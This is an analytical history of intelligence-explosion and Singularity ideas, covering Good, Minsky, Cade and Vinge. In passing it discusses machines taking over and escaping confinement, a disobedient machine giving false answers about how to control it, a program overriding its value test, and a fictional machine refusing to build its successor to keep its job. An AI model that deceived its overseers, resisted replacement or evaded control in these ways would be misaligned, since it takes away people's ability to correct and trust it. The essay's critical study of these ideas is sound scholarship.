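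The argument fails at the fourth step. Every machine can design a better one, as Good said, and the gains can still shrink until progress levels off, as they do when *k* is below one. An explosion also depends on how long each generation takes. If each machine improved on the one before by the same amount but took twice as long to design as the one before, progress would slow from the start.

Good's argument is more convincing for a weaker conclusion. In 1962 he defined a development as explosive if it is far faster than anything science has seen before, so a single year of very rapid gains could qualify even if progress then levelled off. The claim that human intelligence would be "left far behind" doesn't require an explosion, because Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine puts the first one far ahead of every person. The argument doesn't establish a runaway, in which machines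 keep improving by large amounts at short intervals until they meet some physical limit.

A machine might also not want to design its successor. Good recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refused because it didn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This removes the conflict of interest only if the machine regards its much-altered later self as the same machine.

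Barrat noted that people who quote the passage often leave out the proviso about docility. That proviso has its own problem, because Good relied on the machine to tell people how to control it. A machine that answers honestly and completely is already obedient in the way that matters most, while a disobedient machine may give a false answer. The machine's advice could therefore help people keep control they already had, but not gain it in the first place.

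### Do gains keep paying for further gains?

The missing premise is that gains in intelligence keep making further gains possible. Good came closest to stating it in a reply to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical in itself, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

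The passage gives no evidence for the figure. The comparison between an ordinary baby and Newton lends it some support, but an ultraintelligent machine must by definition far surpass all people in every intellectual activity, and Newton did not. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* also contains a counterexample. Good priced the simulation of a brain at $100 billion, or ten dollars for each of ten billion artificial neurons. At that rate, twice the money would buy twenty billion neurons. Two pages later he reported an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, which would be thirty billion, and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they are not, more neurons alone are not enough for ultraintelligence, and the extra money must pay for something else, such as better organisation, whose price nobody knew.

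Even if Good was right about the first doubling, an explosion needs many more. If each further step in intelligence costs twice as much as the last, ten steps multiply the cost by 1,024. The machines would have to bring prices down as they went. Good had this in mind in 1962 when he proposed asking the machine for a "far more economical" design as well as a larger one. Suppose each generation halves the price of hardware. If the next step needs twice as much hardware, the cost stays the same and the process can continue. If it needs four times as much, the cost doubles with every generation and eventually becomes unaffordable. The same reasoning applies to the time and the experiments that each design requires. Good expected the work to need a great deal of experiment, at least at first, and an intelligent machine can choose better experiments but can't always make them run faster.

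Whether the explosion happens therefore depends on two rates: how fast machines make design easier and how fast the next improvement gets harder. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't settle which is greater. Yudkowsky restated Good's step in these terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", and called it an open problem. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. His case is a reasonable conjecture, as he treated it in 1962, when he offered odds against a ceiling instead of ruling one out.

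### A million Keyneses

Since the machine would be very expensive, Good tried to estimate what it would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had valued his fellow economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million, and Good took this sum as a unit, the keynes. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more than one keynes, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative. He suggested a megakeynes, or a million keynes, which is £10^17.

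He doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes, a thousandth of a keynes or £100 million, to build it. His $100 billion simulation of a brain would have cost about £36 billion at the time (at $2.80 to the pound), about 360 times what he expected to be available. A millikeynes would therefore buy only a small chance of success, and he asked how large that chance had to be.

The prize is 1,000,000 keynes and the cost is 0.001 keynes, so the break-even chance of success is 0.001 divided by 1,000,000, or one in a billion (10^-9). The online transcription of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made in 1999, gives Good's figure as "108", with a note by the transcriber to check the superscript. Neither 108 nor 10^8 can be a probability, since both exceed one. The most likely reading is 10^-8, one in a hundred million, with the minus sign lost. At that chance,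 Good is right that the expenditure would be justified, because the expected return is a hundredth of a keynes, or £1,000 million, ten times the outlay of £100 million.

The weak point in Good's argument is that his calculation leaves out a possibility he had mentioned, that the machine's value could be negative. A very large possible gain can justify a project with a small chance of success, but an equally large possible loss counts just as much against it. Suppose a successful machine might be worth either plus or minus one megakeynes. With a 10^-8 chance of success, the project covers its cost only if the good outcome has a probability of at least 55 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the machine's expected value is zero, and no reduction in cost makes it worth building. If the bad outcome is worse than the good one is good, as many people would say of human extinction,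 the good outcome's probability must be higher still.

Good listed some ways the value could be negative or doubtful. The human race might become redundant. A machine might be able to feel pain, especially if its artificial neurons were chemical, and people would have to ask whether to dismantle it once it became obsolete. In his conclusions he wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", which makes it hard to see how anyone could put a value on it.

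### From "survival" to "extinction"

Late in life, Good became pessimistic about ultraintelligent machines. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, it asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton gave a copy to Barrat, who printed an extract. In it Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, noted that he had written it during the Cold War, and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

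This wording comes from Barrat's extract, which quotes Good's own note directly. Good never publicly corrected the paper. When Virginia Tech, where he had worked since 1967, reissued three pages of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as a technical report in 2005, the first sentence still read "survival".

Good did not withdraw the idea of an intelligence explosion in the note, and he had already named extermination as a possible result in 1958. But his view of the people who would build the machines had changed. In the 1962 essay he imagined that the first two machines might be American and Russian. They would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to join into a single machine, which he thought the United Nations should control. By 1998 he expected rivalry between countries to make control impossible.

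## What did Minsky and other AI researchers make of machines smarter than people?

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was a founder of artificial intelligence (AI), a field Good wrote about from outside. With John McCarthy, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, he wrote the proposal for the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. AI Newsletter (2006) reprinted the opening, in which the four men said they would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve at the time, and "improve themselves". They thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in two months. AI researchers were therefore planning to work on self-improving machines two years before Good's lecture at IBM.

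### What a program needs to improve itself

In 1961, aged 33, Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", a remark included in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts. That year he also said that problem-solving machines would strongly influence the coming era and "quite possibly" dominate it, as quoted in *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* in American Scientist.

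In a September 1966 article for Scientific American, Minsky explained how machines might become smarter than people. The key passage is in the magazine's 2016 reprint, *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky wrote that a program needs two things to improve itself substantially: at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and some ability to recognise an improvement. He saw no reason why a machine couldn't have both. With a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. He considered the programs of 1966 "not quite smart enough" because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. But he predicted that once people had written programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

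Good had argued from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but Minsky asked what a program would have to be able to do, which is easier to test. His account has a threshold like von Neumann's. A program below it can improve only programs simpler than itself, just as von Neumann's small machines can build only machines simpler than themselves.

Recognising an improvement in general intelligence is hard. A programmer can compare two versions of a draughts program by having them play a thousand games, but there is no such test for general intelligence. Suppose that one proposed change in ten is an improvement, and that good and bad changes are equally large. A program that judges 95 per cent of changes correctly accepts about two good ones for every bad one and gets better, but one that judges 85 per cent correctly accepts more bad changes than good ones and gets worse. As a program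 improves and good changes become rarer, it needs better judgement to keep improving. Minsky didn't discuss this, and like Good he gave no reason why the process should continue.

Minsky also wrote briefly about control, saying that intellectually superior beings would utterly change human activities and aspirations whether or not people could keep some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". He returned to the danger in his 1984 afterword to Vinge's *True Names*. Outside AI, Warren Brodey and Nilo Lindgren took the 1966 article seriously. They quoted its line about a rapid evolutionary process in *Human Enhancement Beyond the Machine Age* and told designers to feel some urgency because parts of artificial intelligence had already arrived.

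### The disputed interview in Life

The best-known forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in Life magazine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then teach itself, reach genius level in a few months and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. Other researchers told Darrach that this timetable was somewhat wishful, and many asked for 15 years, but by his account they all agreed that such a machine would come.

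Darrach also reported an argument from Minsky's group at MIT that a computer that can program a computer would soon lead to one that can design and build a far more intelligent computer, and so on indefinitely. Minsky feared that "the spiral could get out of control". He did not think people could just switch the machine off, because by then it might be defending the country or running the economy, and the Russians were only about three years behind. Darrach added that programmers could make a machine test its decisions for their value to people, but that an autonomous machine could presumably write another program to override the test.

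Minsky denied making the forecast. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he said Darrach had made the quotation up. Muehlhauser gathered the evidence on the dispute, and most of it counts against Darrach. Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that many of the quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". He also said his team never demonstrated the robot for Darrach, because the team was changing computers at the time. Yet Darrach's article opens with him watching the robot push a block off a platform. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think* (1979), attributed Shakey's fame to "scurrilous publicity".

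Minsky's later account of his own views isn't reliable either. He said in 1997 that he had shared McCarthy's opinion that an intelligent machine would take "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no source for Minsky using that line before 1981. In 1967 Minsky had written that "within a generation" people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. A generation is much longer than eight years but far more definite than four to four hundred. In a filmed interview, he remembered telling the director Stanley Kubrick, who was preparing *2001: A Space Odyssey*, that computers in 2001 would speak well but probably not understand what they were saying. If he remembered correctly, he was more cautious in private than in his 1967 book.

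The forecast of three to eight years is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed. The rebuttal might show which other quotations he rejected, but Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy. The idea of a runaway is safer to attribute to Minsky, since he had published it himself four years before the forecast.

### "They will be our children"

Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, described another route to superhuman minds, gradually replacing the human brain. He began with the limits of the body, noting that better health care had raised the average lifespan but the maximum had stayed near 115 years. For the limits of the mind, he cited Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who had reviewed many experiments on memory and found that people never learned and retained more than about two bits of information per second for long. At that rate,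 someone learning twelve hours a day for a hundred years would store about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc.

Minsky expected people to attach devices to their brains and eventually to replace every part. Building a brain with a trillion components one piece at a time would take far too long, but a million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, would finish in about 17 minutes. He expected such machines to come from nanotechnology, which means building things by placing each atom exactly. If one machine took a week to copy itself, and each copy did the same, their number would double every week and pass a billion in 30 weeks. The new brains could think a million times faster than ours, so half a minute would seem like a year.

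His arithmetic is right, but it covers only manufacturing and speed. Someone must first know what to build, and Minsky thought every existing machine lacked dozens or hundreds of the ingredients of human thought. Landauer's figure also covers only what people could remember of words, pictures and sounds when tested. Minsky admitted that nobody had a well-founded estimate of how much information skills such as painting or skiing require.

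In this article Minsky said that people must take care with anything able to reproduce itself, but he didn't mention programs that rewrite themselves or ask whether people could keep control. He saw little sense in thinking of "us" and "them", and preferred the roboticist Hans Moravec's name for intelligent machines, our "mind children". Robots would inherit the earth, Minsky concluded, "but they will be our children". If people gradually become the machines, the question of who controls whom matters much less. But it still matters if engineers build a separate machine first, as he had imagined in 1966, because that machine wouldn't share people's values just because they called it their child.

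### The idea outside Minsky's circle

The Polish novelist Stanislaw Lem argued in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) that scientific information was growing faster than the number of people able to deal with it, so civilisation might have to automate research. He discussed Ashby's intelligence amplifier as one way to do this, and considered the danger of depending on machines whose reasoning nobody could follow. A complete English translation appeared only in 2013, which limited the book's influence on British and American writers.

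Muehlhauser's timeline quotes at length a 1966 argument by C. M. Cade about competition between states. Cade thought that building a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort, and that any nation that paid for one would want to use it fully, including for decisions of national policy. If its leaders restricted the machine's information, they would get poor advice, but if they didn't, they would in effect hand the country over to it. A nation led by such a machine would soon dominate the others, so somebody was sure to build one, and other nations would have to follow or submit. Cade expected this to end in a single authority ruling the whole Earth.

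Cade's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because rivalry alone pushes each government to give up control if the machine's advice is so good that no human government can compete. The last step of his argument is weaker, since several countries with equally good machines might hold one another in check, as nuclear powers did. D. F. Jones used a similar rivalry in his novel *Colossus*, published the same year.

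In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz repeated a more cautious version of Good's claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and added that the machine might instead make the human race redundant. He thought it unlikely that a "merely intelligent man" could predict the machine's effects, though he found the temptation to speculate irresistible. Vinge made this unpredictability the central point of his 1993 NASA paper.

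Donald Conant, at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, made the strongest claim for the importance of AI. In *Synergy and Artificial Intelligence*, Conant (1972) wrote that high-level AI, if it came within the next several decades, would probably matter more to society than any other area then under investigation. He acknowledged that most American scientists seemed to think a highly intelligent machine was too difficult for their generation to build, although 35 of 42 AI researchers in a recent survey had expected one in 10 to 100 years.

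Conant based his optimism partly on hardware. He estimated that the brain stores up to 10^15 bits, about a thousand times as much as the largest computer memory of the day. Electronic devices were shrinking tenfold every five years, fast enough to close a thousandfold gap in fifteen years. He also compared a computer with a person using a desk calculator. The computer had about a billionth of the brain's speed and memory but solved narrow problems a million times faster, so Conant concluded that it was 10^15 times better organised for such work. That figure is weak evidence about intelligence in general, because the brain did not evolve to do arithmetic.

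Conant's argument for self-improvement is better. He argues that an artificial intelligence would have a much better chance than people of improving itself rapidly, because it could read its own hardware diagrams and program, while people understand little of their own brains. Reading these would give it the model of its own workings that Minsky had asked for. But Conant also wanted the program to learn from its environment and reorganise itself internally, and the diagrams would not show what it had learned, just as the wiring of Good's trained net would not show what the net had learned. In his conclusions, Conant calls for a major national effort to develop AI and mentions no dangers.

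The mathematician Jack Schwartz doubted much of what AI researchers promised but, like Good, thought runaway progress was possible. In 1987 he wrote that if people could create artificial intelligence at all, there was little reason to think that early successes could not lead "swiftly" to superintelligence. He expected this to bring a new economics, a new sociology and a new history.

### Why no research followed

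In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the ultraintelligent machine, and hoped people would thoroughly discuss its implications and safeguards by 1980. AI researchers founded no such association, but people outside the field did in the 1990s.

One explanation is that AI programs did less than researchers had promised. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, told McCorduck that he found "explosive growth" at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, but that the problems looked much harder when he returned as a graduate student a few years later. Methods that worked in simple demonstrations didn't seem to work on larger problems. This helps explain the silence of the late 1970s, but not of the 1960s, when Minsky and others expected rapid success but started no research on the consequences.

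Many researchers already thought machines smarter than people were far off before the disappointments of the 1970s. In 1963 Shannon considered what people would do if machines became cleverer than they were and started to take over. He answered that "this bridge is a long way in the future", if people ever had to cross it at all. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later still. Most of them therefore had little reason to treat the subject as urgent, but distance can't fully explain the lack of urgency, because more than a quarter expected such machines within their own working lives.

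Funders also wanted results they could use. The Mansfield Amendment required DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to favour military missions over basic research. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. That August, the incoming chairman of SIGART, a professional association for AI researchers, told members that their field had come under critical review. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who had helped lead the Shakey project and later wrote a history of the field, called the decade from 1975 a boom for AI, because the promise of applications kept total funding up. Much of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. One, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

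Money was available, but it drew researchers towards narrow programs and away from general intelligence. This explains why few people tried to build a self-improving machine, but it explains less well why so few wrote about what such a machine might do, since writing takes little money.

Some critics of AI kept attention on whether machines could think at all. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem of mathematical logic rules out machine intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Muehlhauser judged Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) was still answering the belief that computers would never really think, and he returned to it in 1994.

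However, Muehlhauser also found that AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus, so answering him can't have taken much of their time. Some criticism was also about ethics rather than whether machines could think. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum asked which tasks people should refuse to give to computers, even if computers could do them. McCorduck discussed his book in a chapter on whether people should create artificial intelligence if they can. In its October newsletter, SIGART (1973) printed about six pages by Rob Kling on the social effects of AI, and about seventeen on chess. Researchers could therefore discuss ethics without discussing machines that surpass their makers.

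Concern for the field's reputation probably mattered more. Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that Minsky and his colleagues had been misfits in computing twenty years earlier. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". In 1984 he chaired a discussion in which senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could bring an "AI winter", and he urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public. After the *Life* article, anyone who talked about incalculable powers risked more ridicule, though Schwartz, as a critic, had less to lose. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because these researchers were warning against exaggeration in general and did not mention superintelligence.

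None of this accounts for the optimists of the 1960s, who had heard warnings, including one from the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960. Some of them may not have seen being overtaken as a harm to prevent. Minsky left open whether people would want to keep control. Darrach's article, which is unreliable, quotes Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, as saying that if people and machines came into conflict, he would side with intelligent life "no matter in what medium it may arise". Researchers who did want to prevent machines from overtaking people had little to work on. The best programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, so nobody could run an experiment on a machine that was getting out of control.

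## How did Vinge turn these ideas into "the Singularity"?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and for many years wrote fiction mainly in the summer and at Christmas. He retired in 2000 to write full time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He liked hard science fiction, in which writers try to work out realistically what technology could do, and this led him to a problem he never fully solved.

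Vinge started with "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), the first story he sold in the United States, about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have amplified. He proposed a sequel about a superintelligent human. John W. Campbell, who had written about a self-improving machine in 1935 and now edited the magazine Analog, rejected it because he thought nobody could write such a story. Classics of Science Fiction's *if we cant imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025) calls this silly, since Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. But an author writing about a rocket only has to imagine what a good engineer might build, while one writing from inside the mind of someone cleverer than any engineer has to supply that person's ideas.

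The problem soon affected settings as well as characters. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge said he also liked large-scale stories, with empires spanning planets or stars. If superhuman minds arrive before such empires do, those minds will have shaped the world in which the stories are set, and neither Vinge nor his readers could say what that world would be like.

### From a panel to a NASA symposium

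Vinge first used the word "singularity" for this in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In January 1983 he published a column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. He later listed it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives no earlier example of the word in this sense.

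In the column, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this prospect already troubled some science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He argued that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

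He found another way around the problem in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Its characters travel into the far future inside stasis fields, where time stands still, and come out to find the rest of humanity gone. SF Encyclopedia explains that the book implies the Singularity took place while they were in stasis. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he changed the laws of physics so that Earth lies in a region of the galaxy called the Slow Zone, where only limited artificial intelligence can exist. A war, a gap in time and a change in physics all kept superhuman minds out of the way so that he could write about ordinary ones.

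Vinge also described the problem in a commentary in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987). He wrote that he had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself "precipitated over an abyss" (quoted in Leggiere, *True Names...And Other Dangers*). Extrapolation usually fails because the forecaster has missed something, but Vinge thought he had extrapolated correctly and reached a point beyond which extrapolation would stop working.

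Vinge gave his fullest statement of the idea in March 1993, at a symposium at NASA's Lewis Research Center. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the symposium was meant to encourage thought about the science and technology needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. Vinge told the audience to expect superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter.

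### Four routes and a change of speed

Vinge (1993) began with four ways in which science might produce minds greater than ours:

1. Engineers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
3. The links between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
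4. Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

He gave the number of routes as one reason to be confident that the event would happen, because any one of them is enough. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 per cent. But Vinge also said that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware. If those three succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 51 per cent. His forecast of 2005 to 2030 rested largely on steady improvement in hardware. The shorter text that circulates as *Technological Singularity* omits the words "in large part" and "largely", which makes the forecast seem to depend on hardware alone.

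Vinge explained why progress would then speed up by comparing it with the step from animals to people. Animals adapt and sometimes invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation by letting creatures live or die. People can simulate "what if?" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond the lower animals. They could also create still more intelligent machines, each in less time than the last. Changes that people had expected to take a million years might then happen within the next century.

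Unlike Good's argument, this one has a precedent, because human thought proved faster than natural selection. But simulation saves time only where the thinker already knows enough to simulate correctly, and the rest still needs experiments. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. Thinking a million times faster would cut it to about one year, a tenfold gain.

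### What Vinge changed in von Neumann and Good

Vinge looked for earlier versions of his idea only after he had published it. He told Locus in 2001 that he used the NASA paper to look at precursors (the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints his remarks). In it, he quoted Ulam's sentence and said that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

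Vinge's version changes the cause of the break. People may still be inventing everything in Ulam's sentence, but in Vinge's version superhuman intelligences take over that role, which makes the future hard for people to foresee. Vinge later made von Neumann's idea depend on his own. In a 2008 interview with David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that without superhuman intelligence, progress would probably never become too fast for people to understand.

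Vinge's quotation from Good joins two passages some 45 pages apart in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The first is the famous passage on the intelligence explosion. In the second, from his conclusions, Good predicts that an ultraintelligent machine will more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. Vinge marked the gap with an ellipsis, so he did not misquote Good. The date doesn't follow from the argument about machines designing machines, which gives no date, but a reader who sees only the joined text may think it does. Good's remark about an "unimaginable" transformation of society, also in his conclusions, is closer to Vinge's own claim than anything Vinge quoted.

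Vinge praised Good for capturing the essence of runaway growth in machine intelligence but complained that he did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The complaint is a little unfair, because Good had raised the possibility in the same paper that the human race might become redundant. But Good had also hoped that the machine would be docile, a hope Vinge gave up.

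### Signs that it will not happen, and why it will if it can

Vinge next asked what people would see if no Singularity were coming. Machines might be unable to think, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued, or the brain might be far more powerful than most participants in a 1992 workshop on thinking machines believed. In either case, he expected improvements in hardware to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". This period would probably seem like a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress that Stent had predicted in 1969.

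A stall in hardware would count against the Singularity, but continued improvement is weaker evidence in its favour, because design software can help engineers produce the next chip without being intelligent. Damien Sullivan made this point in a discussion on the extropians' mailing list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He said that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason for that loop to become explosive.

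Vinge also listed signs that the Singularity was approaching. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until there was true technological unemployment. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing in the 1960s, he could easily come up with ideas that would take decades to reach the general public, but by 1993 the delay seemed to be about eighteen months. He admitted that the change might just reflect his own loss of imagination with age.

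Vinge argued that if the Singularity is possible, it will happen, even if every government understands the danger and is terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Cade had made a similar argument about rival nations in 1966, but Vinge extended it to every kind of competition. He also thought that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine.

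The argument is strong against a ban in one country, or one that countries can break in secret. It is weaker when applied to the final step of building a superhuman machine. A country gains by automating its factories, but by Vinge's own account a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, so whoever builds it can't count on gaining anything. Rivals who understood this would race until just before that step and stop. But they would have to recognise when they had reached that point, and Vinge expected the decisive event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters". Competition therefore makes the Singularity hard to avoid mainly if nobody can tell in advance where the threshold lies.

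Vinge wrote that people still had the freedom to set the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, since even the largest begins with something small, but added that people might not know which nudge was the right one.

### Joining people to machines

Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification would offer a safer route. He complained that people who talk about superhuman minds usually imagine an AI project, though work on networks and interfaces might lead to the same result without its developers noticing. He suggested several projects that computer scientists could start at once. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a person and a computer. This might encourage research on such teams, just as admitting programs had encouraged research on computer chess. Software for group work could treat the group as a single organism and separate members' expertise from their egos.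 Programs that help people make decisions could take more guidance from their users.

Vinge thought progress was fastest on the Internet. He believed the computer systems of 1993 would have broken down under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups where the people who ran those systems helped one another.

Other projects involved the nervous system. A direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes precisely. Adding the link to normal sight instead of replacing it would be far harder. Vinge suggested that the electrodes might need to be in place while the brain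 was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

These examples weaken Vinge's argument that amplification is the easier route because engineers can build on the human brain without first understanding it. Chess teams and discussion groups don't require that understanding, since they don't intervene in the brain, but closer links between brains and computers require some of it.

It is also unclear when an amplified person would count as superhuman. If top marks on an intelligence test were enough, Vinge's example of a person with a good workstation already qualified in 1993, yet the human era had not ended. He recalled that someone in the audience in 1982 thought people and technology had merged into a superhuman whole centuries ago. Sullivan argued in 1998 that large companies already produce things no single mind can grasp, such as a Boeing 747. People with tools can therefore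 surpass every individual without making the world unintelligible, so amplification would have to go much further to produce the break Vinge had in mind.

Amplifying human intelligence did not reassure Vinge about safety either. One informal reviewer pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly, so Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one based on "fang and talon". He felt sure only that amplification deserved consideration and might give people more options. He was more hopeful in a later interview, 3:AM Magazine's *time will tell*, where he said that people had a lot of potential for moral improvement and that amplification and the Internet both looked very attractive.

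### Faster minds and greater minds

The NASA paper contrasts "weak" superhumanity, a mind that is only faster, with "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. One week in the outside world would seem like about 19,000 years to a mind running at a million times human speed. Vinge thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. But it would still think human thoughts, and a novelist can portray it to some extent by spending a month on a decision the character makes in a few seconds. Strong superhumanity was the kind Campbell had said nobody could write about.

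Vinge found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he thought communication would be central. People exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, and this helps keep one mind separate from another. Superhuman minds could exchange them at any speed, including far faster than speech. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. He doubted that human ideas of good and evil would still apply, because he thought they assume separate and unchanging minds.

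The difference between faster minds and minds of a different kind matters to Vinge's whole argument. If machines are only faster, people could still understand what the machines had done, given enough time. The stronger claim, that people could never understand it, requires a different kind of mind.

### How much can anyone know?

In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for Wired magazine (Kelly, 1995), Vinge said that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity. Yet he said a great deal about that period, which he could not have done if this were literally true. In the NASA paper, he predicted faster progress and minds that merge, and said that strongly superhuman minds would probably consist of many cooperating parts, some of them very competent. In an essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention, which he attached to his 1998 replies to critics, he imagined billions of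 linked minds competing much as bacteria do. Bacteria exchange genes even across very different types, so the losers' solutions survive. Losing minds would likewise continue to take part rather than die.

Vinge knew that this was inconsistent. He wrote in 1998 that he liked to speculate, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. In a message headed *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson concluded that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and accepted Vinge's milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable".

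Vinge usually argued for the stronger claim by analogy. He told Orban in 2008 that a goldfish could not understand their interview, and that people stood in the same relation to superhuman minds. But a goldfish has no language and, as far as anyone knows, no general ideas, so its failure doesn't show that a creature with both would fail too. Hanson had argued that any mind at the human level could understand higher ones at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He even called it "fairly imaginable" that a superhuman's conscious part might be no deeper than a person's but could draw on extraordinarily good intuition.

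The programmer Hal Finney showed that even the animal analogy allows some prediction. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it flies away from large animals. This simple model of human behaviour works because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches do well on equally simple models. Finney concluded that people might predict some posthuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it.

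A reasonable version of Vinge's claim is that people can know some general facts about a superhuman world but few of the particulars. Superhuman minds will presumably need energy and obey the laws of physics, but people cannot infer from this what those minds will invent or whether they will leave any energy for humans. The claim also depends on the observer. Vinge agreed in 1998 that someone who became superhuman would experience the change as a moving horizon. He still preferred the term "singularity" because the change might be as great as that from an embryo to a child, and he doubted that the person would remain the same in any useful sense.

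The strongest version would also undermine his advice about avalanches, because people who could know nothing about the result would have no reason to prefer one starting point to another. In an interview with Ottinger (2011), *a chat with vernor vinge*, he called the consequences "essentially unknowable". He then said that people could influence them, that a very quick transition would probably be dangerous, and that a military arms race would be a bad way to begin. Each of these judgments assumes some knowledge of how the beginning affects the outcome.

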